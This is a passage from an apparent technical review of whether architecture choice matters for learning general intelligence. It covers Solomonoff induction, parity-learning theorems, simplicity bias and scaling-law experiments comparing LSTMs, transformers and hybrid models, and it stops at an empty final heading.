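In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a bias that covers every computable pattern. His ideal learner treats each computer program as a hypothesis about how the data are generated, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. After each bit of data, the learner multiplies every program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that bit. It predicts the next bit by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

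Suppose that the shortest program that computes the true probabilities is K bits long. Because it starts with a weight of 2^(−K), the weighted average can never give the data less than 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives them. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds the true program's by at most K bits, however long the sequence. A standard inequality converts this into a limit on the errors in its predictions:

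Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

Here Mₜ is the learner's probability that bit t is 1, μₜ is the true probability, and E is the average over sequences that the true process could produce. For a 1,000-bit program the total is at most about 347, so on average the learner's probability is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 bits, even if the sequence never ends.

No computer can run this learner. Computing the average requires determining which programs will eventually output another bit, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. No computable substitute can match the learner on every computable sequence either. For any computable predictor, a short program can generate a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor will do badly on this sequence for ever, whereas Solomonoff's learner would eventually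 predict it well.

Marcus Hutter, one of the three authors of the 2026 paper, extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, treats every program q as a possible world and scores each policy π by

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q)

where R(π, q) is the total reward that the policy would collect in world q. AIXI follows the policy with the highest score. It is uncomputable too.

Both ideals depend on a choice of programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the choice matters little over a very long sequence, but it can dominate a short one. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a badly chosen language can keep AIXI from ever exploring. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same objection to Goldblum and colleagues' claim that real data are simple, asking what the data are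 simple relative to. They answer by giving the ideal learner access to everything its builders already know or can look up. They prove that no predictor can do much better than this learner unless the predictor's code already contains extra information about the data.

That defines the best possible learner well, but it applies equally to every architecture, so it doesn't rank them. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of the transformer is a historical accident rather than a consequence of the task of predicting language. They add that perhaps even Plato could have found the transformer if he had infinite computation to search for good predictors.

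An ideal method can be impractical even when a computer can run it. Leonid Levin described a universal problem-solver, which applies when a computer can check whether an answer is right. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones, until one produces a correct answer. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give its guarantee as

T_U(x) ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) · T_A(x)

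where T_A is the time taken by the best specialised solver A, and ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. The multiplier is the same for every instance x of the problem, but for a solver of only 1,000 bits it is about 10³⁰¹. Levin's method is completely general, builds in no human knowledge of the problem and can use any amount of computation. It fits the principle of *The Bitter Lesson* about as well as any method could, and it is useless for all but tiny problems.

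Achille and Soatto argue that the purpose of learning is to reduce that multiplier. They prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information the training data share with the solution. If the data supply 900 of the 1,000 bits, the search becomes up to 2⁹⁰⁰ times faster. They also warn that a model with enough computation and an answer-checker could behave like a "savant", solving problems by brute force without acquiring strategies that transfer to other problems. A curve of accuracy against scale would not distinguish this model from one that had learned such strategies unless the time spent per problem was also included. This makes one kind of evidence that Amodei relies on harder to interpret, because recent gains from reinforcement learning come largely from tasks whose answers a computer can check.

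### Learning parity

The parity problem shows how far a standard method can fall short of the ideal on a very simple rule. Somebody secretly picks a subset of 100 bit positions. Each example is a random string of 100 bits, and its label is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in the chosen positions and 0 otherwise. The learner has to identify the chosen subset from 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities.

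School algebra can find which positions count. With three positions, let sᵢ be 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. The string 010 with label 0 shows that s₂ = 0. The string 110 with label 1 shows that s₁ + s₂ is odd, so s₁ = 1. The string 011 with label 1 shows that s₂ + s₃ is odd, so s₃ = 1. With 100 positions, each example gives one equation in 100 unknowns, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. Slightly more than 100 random examples will almost certainly provide the 100 independent equations needed, and solving them takes about a million elementary steps. But elimination fails if a modest fraction of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows an efficient replacement.

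Gradient descent has much more trouble learning parity rules. Any two different rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has moved towards a wrong rule has come no closer to the right one. The gradient averaged over many examples is therefore almost the same whichever input positions the right rule counts. The differences are exponentially small, and a tiny amount of noise hides them.

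Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turn this into a theorem about gradient descent with large batches of examples and a little random noise. In the limit of very large batches, the network's advantage over coin-flipping on n-bit parity is at most roughly

(J / σ) · 2^(−n/2)

where σ is the size of the noise and J measures how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random. For 100 bits the last factor is about 10⁻¹⁵. The theorem covers any architecture and any starting weights, provided that the designer didn't know the secret positions. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for finite sets of examples, in which an adversary may choose the tiny errors in each gradient.

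Neither theorem quite covers everyday training, which uses small random batches and has no adversary. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that everyday training also fails if the starting weights are random. In a small experiment, they trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, in which each square was black with probability one half. The label showed whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, although it had almost six times as many examples as there were squares.

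Parity is much easier to learn when the training data include worked steps. Suppose 64 of the 100 positions count. A teacher can pair them off and give the parity of each pair, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, until the 63rd step gives the answer. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so there are at most about 13,000 candidate pairs at any step, and the gradient easily picks out the right one. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer trained on all these steps can learn the rule in a single gradient update. If the model has to continue from its own intermediate answers, it still needs only a logarithmic number of updates, provided extra data let it check the steps for consistency. Other researchers had already shown that recurrent networks can learn parity efficiently from supervised steps.

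The proof makes the transformer's task easier by fixing one layer in advance. That layer converts the average of two values into their parity, so the model has to learn only which positions to attend to. The teacher must also know the secret positions to write the steps, which means the hardest part of the problem is solved in the data rather than by the learner. Even so, switching to another standard architecture wouldn't make the problem feasible without those steps, while adding them to the training data makes it easy for both transformers and recurrent networks. In this example the training data matter much more than the choice between those architectures.

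### A network built to learn anything learnable

Abbe and Sandon also prove a positive result that seems to contradict the negative one. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then some neural network of polynomial size learns the same class almost as accurately when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. Parity is one such class. In this sense, deep learning is universal for efficient learning. This property is much stronger than the universal approximation described earlier, because the theorem covers training as well as representation.

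The proof constructs a neural network with a memory and a circuit that runs the chosen learning algorithm. Gradient descent only writes examples to the memory. When an example arrives, the circuit sets certain neurons so that the gradient step records it by changing particular weights and leaving the others almost unchanged. The circuit's own neurons sit at points where their activation function is flat, so their gradients are zero and training doesn't damage the circuit. After enough examples, the circuit reads them from memory, runs the algorithm and outputs the prediction. For parity, the algorithm could be Gaussian elimination.

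The paper concedes that its choices are "in many ways unreasonable". Nobody uses its activation function in practice, and the learning rate is so high that training keeps overshooting. Running the algorithm directly would be far more efficient than emulating it this way. The paper sketches how a more ordinary network might do the same job, but that network would still need carefully designed starting weights. The theorem was meant to show that limits on deep learning need further assumptions, such as large batches with noise or random starting weights.

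This is probably the best theorem for the existence claim. If any efficient algorithm can learn from examples what general intelligence requires, some neural network trained by gradient descent can learn it too. But the theorem counts against an unrestricted indifference claim. An ordinary network and the specially built one can have similar numbers of neurons and be trained on the same examples with the same kind of gradient descent, yet only the special one has been proved to learn parity, because of its starting structure. A forecaster who cites the theorem in support of LLMs would have to show that a transformer with random starting weights has some comparable advantage.

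Defenders of the indifference claim can reply that parity is unusual, and Abbe and Sandon partly agree. In natural images, simple features give partial clues to complicated ones. For instance, a sky-blue pixel in the top left corner is some evidence that the photograph was taken outdoors, which helps predict the objects in it. A network with random weights is likely to pick up some weak clue like this, and gradient descent can improve on it step by step. Parity has no partial clues, since the label looks random to anyone who ignores even one relevant bit. How much the negative result matters for general intelligence depends on how many important problems resemble parity and come without worked steps, which no theorem establishes.

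### The bias towards simple functions

If ordinary networks do well on natural data, their built-in bias must suit it. Goldblum and colleagues argue that this bias is towards simplicity. They tested GPT-3, an early LLM, on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, much as in Solomonoff's scheme. The largest version of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

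Training on human text could explain that result, so they also generated short sequences of two symbols from untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These models produced simple sequences, such as one symbol repeated ten times, exponentially more often than complicated ones, so some of the bias comes from the way the network is built. Goldblum and colleagues draw the same conclusion from other experiments, in which networks generalised well without the usual stochastic training or even without gradients.

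Ebtekar and colleagues survey more recent work that supports the same conclusion. A 2024 proof shows that in ordinary feedforward networks with many neurons in each layer, an unexpectedly large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even a random search among settings that fit the data therefore tends to find a simple function. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions by changing how widely the starting weights were spread. With a moderate spread, each simple function came up often enough to offset the vastly greater number of complicated ones. With a very wide spread, the bias weakened and the networks generalised less well. In 2026, Arthur Jacot proved that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of the weights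 in one widely used type of network closely tracks the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is still unclear whether practical training keeps that measure small.

Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. A 2024 project used data from randomly generated programs, and a 2026 successor also evolved the program generator during training. The trained networks did well on sequences they had not seen. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data cannot fully explain this, because no finite set of examples determines the answers to new ones. The networks must have had a helpful bias before training.

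Some researchers suggest that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical approximation to Solomonoff induction. On this view, training builds programs out of reusable parts, and curve-fitting is a badly incomplete description of it. Researchers who study the insides of networks have found examples, including a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face with an algorithm that uses sines and cosines. If the hypothesis is right, it removes one reason to expect a hard ceiling on what deep learning can do, though limits on data and computation would remain.

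Parity shows that the approximation can be very poor. A program for 100-bit parity needs 100 bits to list the positions plus a short loop, so Solomonoff's learner would learn the rule within a few hundred examples. Standard gradient training does not find such a program, so real networks must be biased towards something other than short programs.

The functions that transformers can learn may include those that combine only a few inputs at a time. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use the fact that any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities over different subsets of the bits. The sparsity ω is the number of parities in the sum, and the degree D is the number of bits in the largest subset. They construct a small transformer that computes such a function and prove that its sharpness, which is how quickly the error rises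 when the weights change slightly, grows no faster than ω · D³. Flatter solutions tend to generalise better. Measured by ω · D³, a parity of 2 bits is very simple and a parity of 50 bits is complicated, although short programs compute both.

To get a guarantee about learning, they assume that training finds a solution at least as flat as the one they construct, with weights at least as small. In their tests, trained models were flatter and had smaller weights than the construction, each by a factor of about 100. The resulting upper limit on the error for a parity of all the input bits grows in proportion to the number of bits if the model writes out intermediate steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. This fits Kim and Suzuki's results but is weaker evidence that parity is hard to learn, because the error can be small even when the upper limit is high.

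The work on simplicity gives the indifference claim some support. Transformers, convolutional networks and plain feedforward networks all seem to share a bias towards simplicity that suits natural data, which would help explain why such different designs work. This work doesn't show that the bias is equally strong in each design, or that they need similar amounts of data. Goldblum and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about general-purpose models, still think the limits on a transformer's computation rule out many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

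### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best "decoys". If the proof were sound, it would refute the method claim for every method that learns from human data, whatever its architecture.

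Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, sets out the argument and disputes it. The proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many samples as needed from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

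Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours acceptable in it, and B is the set of all behaviours. The first term on the right is the success rate of random choice. The margin ε can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than polynomially with the size of the situation. The program therefore only needs to be slightly more human-like than random behaviour, and if even that were intractable, real human-like intelligence would be intractable too.

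The proof then uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which complexity theorists already have strong reasons to consider intractable. A solver receives labelled samples and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than coin-flipping. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. An engineer with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. That program would beat chance if a perfect program existed and score about 50% otherwise. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is thought to be impossible.

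Guerzhoy mainly objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. AI-by-Learning starts out as a problem about human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution. A method that learns human behaviour might not work on those samples. The proof works if AI-by-Learning means learning from arbitrary data, but then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which Leslie Valiant had established by 1984. Guerzhoy adds that if "image recognition" replaced the references to human-like AI, the same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in the ImageNet collection. Neural networks have been able to learn that task since 2012.

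This objection seems to refute the proof as it stands. The mistake resembles a misuse of the no-free-lunch theorem, since both arguments apply a result about arbitrary data to a highly structured world.

Guerzhoy also considers what it would take to repair the proof. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It might use the fact that people can follow algorithms, some of which produce outputs that are very hard to predict. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the written steps are part of the data, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. A repair would also have to rule out any architecture having an inductive bias that happens to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible, so the dispute leaves no theorem that either rules out or guarantees learning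 general intelligence from data.

### World models in general agents

In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They count an agent as general if its chance of achieving any sequence of up to n sub-goals is close to the best possible. The model consists of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach.

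They show how to extract the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals for the next n pulls: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent agent has to choose the likelier one. The experimenter varies r to find the value at which the agent switches goals. That value divided by n estimates the probability that a pull opens the door. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so agents that can handle longer sequences of goals must have more accurate models.

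The requirement does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. For example, an agent can always pull whichever of two levers opens a door more often without any information about how much better that lever is. The theorem is therefore about planning over many steps, which most definitions of general intelligence include.

The theorem constrains what a general agent's behaviour must contain, but not how the agent is built. The probabilities might sit in a separate module, as in the kind of agent Sutton describes, or be spread across the weights of a transformer that nobody designed to have a world model. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a recurrent network, a hybrid or a lookup table, regardless of how the agent learned. The theorem supports Sutton's view that a general agent needs a model of what its actions will lead to, but to use it against LLMs, a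 critic would have to show that their training cannot produce such a model.

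## Controlled experiments on how architectures scale

Theorems provide little information about how much architecture matters in ordinary training. Since 2017, researchers have been measuring how much results differ between architectures trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, and whether the gap shrinks as computation increases. They usually train a series of models of each design, from small to large, and fit a scaling law to the losses.

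### Compute multipliers

Let C₁(L) be the computation that architecture 1 needs to reach loss L, and C₂(L) the computation that architecture 2 needs. The compute multiplier of architecture 2 over architecture 1 is

π(L) = C₁(L) / C₂(L)

Suppose both follow the scaling law L = E + A · C^(−α) with the same floor E, but with their own coefficients A₁ and A₂ and their own exponents α₁ and α₂. Solving for computation gives

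π = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

where C is the budget of architecture 1. The last factor is 1 when the exponents are equal. When architecture 2 has the larger exponent, that factor grows without limit, so at a large enough budget it outweighs any difference in the coefficients.

The reducible loss is L − E, the part of the loss above the floor. If it falls as computation to the power −1/6, halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much computation, and halving it twice takes 4,096 times as much. With an exponent of −1/5, one halving would take 32 times as much computation and two would take 1,024 times as much.

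### Experiments from 2017 to 2022

The early evidence favoured the indifference claim. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grow. For language, they trained two kinds of recurrent network on samples of 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection, and searched for the best model size for each sample. One was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent design before transformers, and the other was the recurrent highway network, which has a quite different internal structure. Both had an exponent of about 0.066, so doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4%. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than LSTMs with two, but improved at the same rate as data grew. Two very different speech recognisers also shared an exponent of about 0.30.

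Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the error curve without making it steeper, and they had found nothing that made it steeper. They suggested that researchers could therefore compare architectures on small datasets. But their exponents measure how error falls with more data, not with more computation. All their language models were also recurrent, and the same slope in two recurrent architectures is weak evidence about other families.

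Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied transformers of up to 1.5 billion weights. Loss fell as a power law in computation, with an exponent of 0.050, and the shape of the network made little difference. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This fits the hypothesis that Amodei, a co-author who was then at OpenAI, had written down in 2017. But a small difference in loss can take a lot of computation to make up. By the paper's formula, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times as much computation.

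That formula has no floor, so its exponent of 0.050 isn't comparable with the 1/6 in the example above. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same data. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones. This would be expected of a network that has to compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The result was an early sign that changing the family of architecture matters more than changing the shape of a transformer.

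Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, made a much broader comparison. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights, on the same web text, and then tested them on language-understanding tasks. The ranking changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, was competitive with the standard transformer at the smallest sizes but fell behind at larger ones. The standard transformer was not the best at every level of compute, but it improved fastest as models grew. The Performer, which approximates attention so that the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length, was among those that improved least. Going from the "base" size (about 220 million weights) to the "large" size (about 740 million) improved its text-prediction score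 by only 2.7%, against 8.4% for the standard transformer.

These results count against picking an architecture from small tests, and against the indifference claim in its plain form. They are weaker evidence about scaling exponents. Tay and colleagues trained every architecture for the same number of steps and with largely the same recipe, so some of the differences may come from settings that suited the standard transformer. They also warn that they poorly scaled up their largest Switch Transformer, a model that sends each token through only part of the network.

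### LSTMs against transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that exponents differ between architectures. They trained three families of small language models on the same web text: LSTMs, early-style transformers, and transformers with later refinements such as a new way of encoding each token's position. They estimated a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the loss above it. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the newer one.

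The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the newer transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, the formula for π implies that the LSTM's disadvantage grows nearly 50-fold for each millionfold increase in its computation. The newer transformer's advantage over the older one grows only about 1.8-fold over the same range, so several years of refinements left the exponent nearly unchanged. Replacing the standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, with an older one did not noticeably change the exponent either.

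The experiments were very small, with at most 29 million weights in the transformers and 20.5 million in the LSTMs. Even the better of the two loss levels is poor. With the floor added back, it is a loss of 4.4, which means the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 80.

The LSTM may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because a two-layer version did worse at every size they tried. They trained it on sequences of 128 tokens but passed error signals back through only 32, which may have kept it from learning connections between more distant tokens. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope.

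The largest figures from Gundlach and colleagues depend on extrapolation. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 budget and roughly 100,000 times the size of their biggest runs. At that scale, all the changes they considered together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% smaller, the gain would be 485-fold, and if it were 25% larger, about 36,000-fold. The size of the gap at modern budgets is therefore close to a guess. The direction of the result is still believable, because Kaplan and colleagues had already found a specific weakness in LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech in which transformers also improved faster.

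The weakness also seems to come from the LSTM's design rather than from recurrence in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM reached a lower training loss than the transformer with the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. A forecaster who looked only at older recurrent networks might have concluded that attention was indispensable.

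Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the gains from better data and better models between GPT-2, from 2019, and OLMo-2, a more recent open model. Better data accounted for more of the improvement, but they call it "naive" to conclude that the model work was much less important. Their comparison also excludes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Their result fits well with that of Gundlach and colleagues if that switch was a large step and most later changes to the transformer were small.

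A gain that grows with scale is hard to spot in advance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new architecture could do worse than the old one in small experiments and overtake it at larger scale, so the small-scale tests that Hestness and colleagues proposed could lead researchers to discard the best candidates. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For one series of large transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* both note that this complicates forecasts that treat better algorithms as extra "effective" computation.

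### The dispute over fixed exponents

If refinements to the transformer rarely change the exponent, there may be a reason. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that a few general mechanisms fix the exponents of today's language models, while the details of the architecture and the data affect only the coefficients. Their formula for the loss is

L = L₀ + a / T^(1/3) + b / w + c / d

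where L₀ is the floor, T is the amount of training, w is the width of the network, d is its depth in layers, and a, b and c are the coefficients.

The first term comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As the predictions become sharper, the gradients shrink, and the loss falls with the cube root of the training time. The second term arises because a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Doubling the width halves the resulting error. The third term arises because most layers of a trained transformer make similar small corrections, so their errors average out, as they do in repeated measurements.

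The exponent for computation can be derived from these terms. A transformer of width w and depth d has about 12w²d weights. For a given number of weights N, loss is lowest when width and depth keep a fixed ratio, so both are proportional to N^(1/3) and the last two terms both fall as N^(−1/3). In a single pass over fresh text, the number of training tokens D is roughly proportional to T, so the first term falls as D^(−1/3). Training takes about 6ND operations, and a budget C is best used when N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Every term then falls as (C^(1/2))^(−1/3), which is C^(−1/6).

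Liu and Gore check this against losses from three families of transformers. For four models from one family, they fitted the exponent for training time instead of setting it to 1/3, and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The support for the width and depth terms is less direct. One family covers a narrow range of sizes, and in another, width and depth always increase together, so its data cannot separate their effects.

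The predicted exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, is also well above the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Liu and Gore could fairly reply that their formula holds only for large, well-trained models, but that means the theory has little bearing on the small experiments in which researchers usually compare architectures.

Many theorists favor the main rival explanation, that the exponents come from patterns in the data, such as the way a few words account for most of a text. This wouldn't help a critic of the indifference claim much, because in some versions of the theory the architecture doesn't affect the exponent.

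In September 2026, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues reported in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that two modifications to the transformer do raise the exponent. A transformer keeps a running set of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it. In a deep network the total becomes so large that the later layers hardly change it. The first modification adds a step between groups of layers that scales the total back down and adds the first group's output again. The second deepens the model during training. About one half to four-fifths of the way through, the program copies the middle layers, stacks the copies on top of the originals and continues training.

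The table gives the measured multipliers over a standard transformer.

| Change to the standard transformer | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper and narrower shape | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Rescaling step | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Rescaling step and a second set of middle layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, with growth during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The multiplier for the deeper shape stays flat as the budget grows, which is consistent with a change in the coefficient. The other multipliers rise. To test the trend, Chen and colleagues trained one growing model of 7.4 billion weights with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, eight times the largest budget they had used for the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the fitted curve predicted. They give a multiplier of 1.8 at that budget and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, which they describe as the budget of a modern training run. Both figures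 rely on the fitted law for the standard transformer, so they are less certain than the 1.55.

In this experiment, Chen and colleagues tuned more carefully than most, searching for the best settings separately for each architecture. When they trained the model with the rescaling step using the standard transformer's settings, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. Unsuitable settings can therefore make different exponents look equal, which weakens the older findings that architecture affects only the coefficient. This also makes the differences that Tay and colleagues measured harder to interpret, since their architectures mostly shared the same settings.

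The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and Gore expect looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, to change only the coefficients if the mechanisms stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that reusing layers instead of storing separate copies increases the computation needed by a roughly constant factor, as Liu and Gore would expect. But the rescaling step is meant to let later layers contribute more, so it may interfere with the averaging across layers that produces Liu and Gore's depth term. If so, their theory doesn't cover the modified network.

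The multipliers may also level off. Chen and colleagues fitted their laws over only a hundredfold range of budgets and assumed that every architecture has the same loss floor. Measuring how loss falls with depth alone, with and without the rescaling step, would help settle which explanation is right.

Even if Liu and Gore are right, their result differs from the indifference claim. The universality they describe assumes a softmax and layers that behave like a transformer's. They expect that other universality classes exist, with other exponents, and hope that studying the present one will help researchers find better ones. Their result is therefore compatible with Branwen's belief that much better architectures remain undiscovered.

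Even if Chen and colleagues are right, the practical effect is modest. They project that the multiplier will rise from 1.6 to 2.7 as the budget grows 100,000-fold (the 1.6 comes from a second dataset, on which they based the projection). They cite a newer optimiser, Muon, which improves efficiency by about 40% at every scale. Over the budgets that developers can afford, a small gain in the exponent may be worth no more than a few such improvements. By contrast, the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that the LSTM's disadvantage would grow about 25-fold over the same range.

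The best architecture also depends on which resource is scarce. When Chen and colleagues had only 100 million tokens of text and trained on them ten times over, making the model bigger took 2.2 times as much computation to reach the same loss as looping the middle layers. Looping worked better because it adds depth without adding weights that can memorise the data. The best number of times to run the middle layers rose from one or two at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest.

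### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues compared two models at a size closer to practical use. Olmo 3 7B is an openly released transformer with about 7 billion weights. Olmo Hybrid replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with the recurrent layers that can track the cups, but its design and training recipe are otherwise almost the same. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with 49% fewer. A token takes about the same computation in both models, so these reductions correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 2. The multipliers differ even though they come from the same pair of training runs, so a multiplier for loss doesn't carry over exactly to a particular ability.

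At the end of the main training stage, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on programming (17.1 against 19.6). It also scored lower on a further programming test that the Olmo developers had kept aside (2.9 against 6.3). Both models then went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, after which the hybrid led slightly on the main programming tests (32.9 against 32.1) and was level on the other. The hybrid trailed in programming at first even though the expressivity theorems might have suggested that its advantage would be clearest there, since the task that only hybrids can do in a single pass resembles running a program.

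The comparison is also less controlled after the main training stage. The hybrid's mid-training used a larger batch size and slightly different data. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid beat the transformer by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the hybrid used a newer method of adapting to long texts. When both used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 at that length, and the hybrid was 3 points behind at 4,000 tokens.

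To find out whether the advantage lies in the exponent or the coefficient, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models of seven sizes, up to about 1 billion weights, each with five amounts of data. They fitted the law

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

to each architecture. When they let all five numbers vary, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable, but the uncertainty was so wide that few differences would have been detectable. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and fitted the rest. The coefficient for data, B, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. This looks like a small difference. But if the other terms were equal, the transformer would need (94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much data to reach the same loss.

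So the best reading of this study is that the hybrid has a better coefficient. It isn't evidence that the exponents are equal, because the second fit assumes they are. Merrill and colleagues also use the first, looser fit to project that the hybrid's saving in data will rise from 1.3-fold at 1 billion weights to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. At 10²² operations, the same fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, with a confidence interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

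They suggest that extra expressivity helps with ordinary text because predicting text involves many separate small tasks. A more expressive network can learn more of these tasks, so it gets more out of each token. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why the gain appears in the coefficient for data.

In separate experiments, Merrill and colleagues tested the expressivity theorems more directly by training small models on short programs in which the last token depends on the whole history. When the models had to track a changing state, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates increased, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed almost perfect. When they had to look up one item in a long list, the transformer and the hybrid did well, but the recurrent network fell to 68% with 128 items. Only the hybrid could reliably do both at once. Without the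 factor of two in its recurrent layers, it lost that ability, and its accuracy fell to 57% at the hardest setting. The theorems' limits apply to unbounded inputs, but in these experiments they appeared at lengths of about a hundred steps.

Work at Meta also supports mixing the two kinds of layer. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) gave transformers, Mamba models and several hybrids, with up to 3 billion weights, the same training budgets. The hybrids beat both pure designs, by up to 2.9% in accuracy on tasks that come with a few worked examples. Two groups using different recurrent layers have now reached the same conclusion, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one training recipe.

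### Loss and general intelligence

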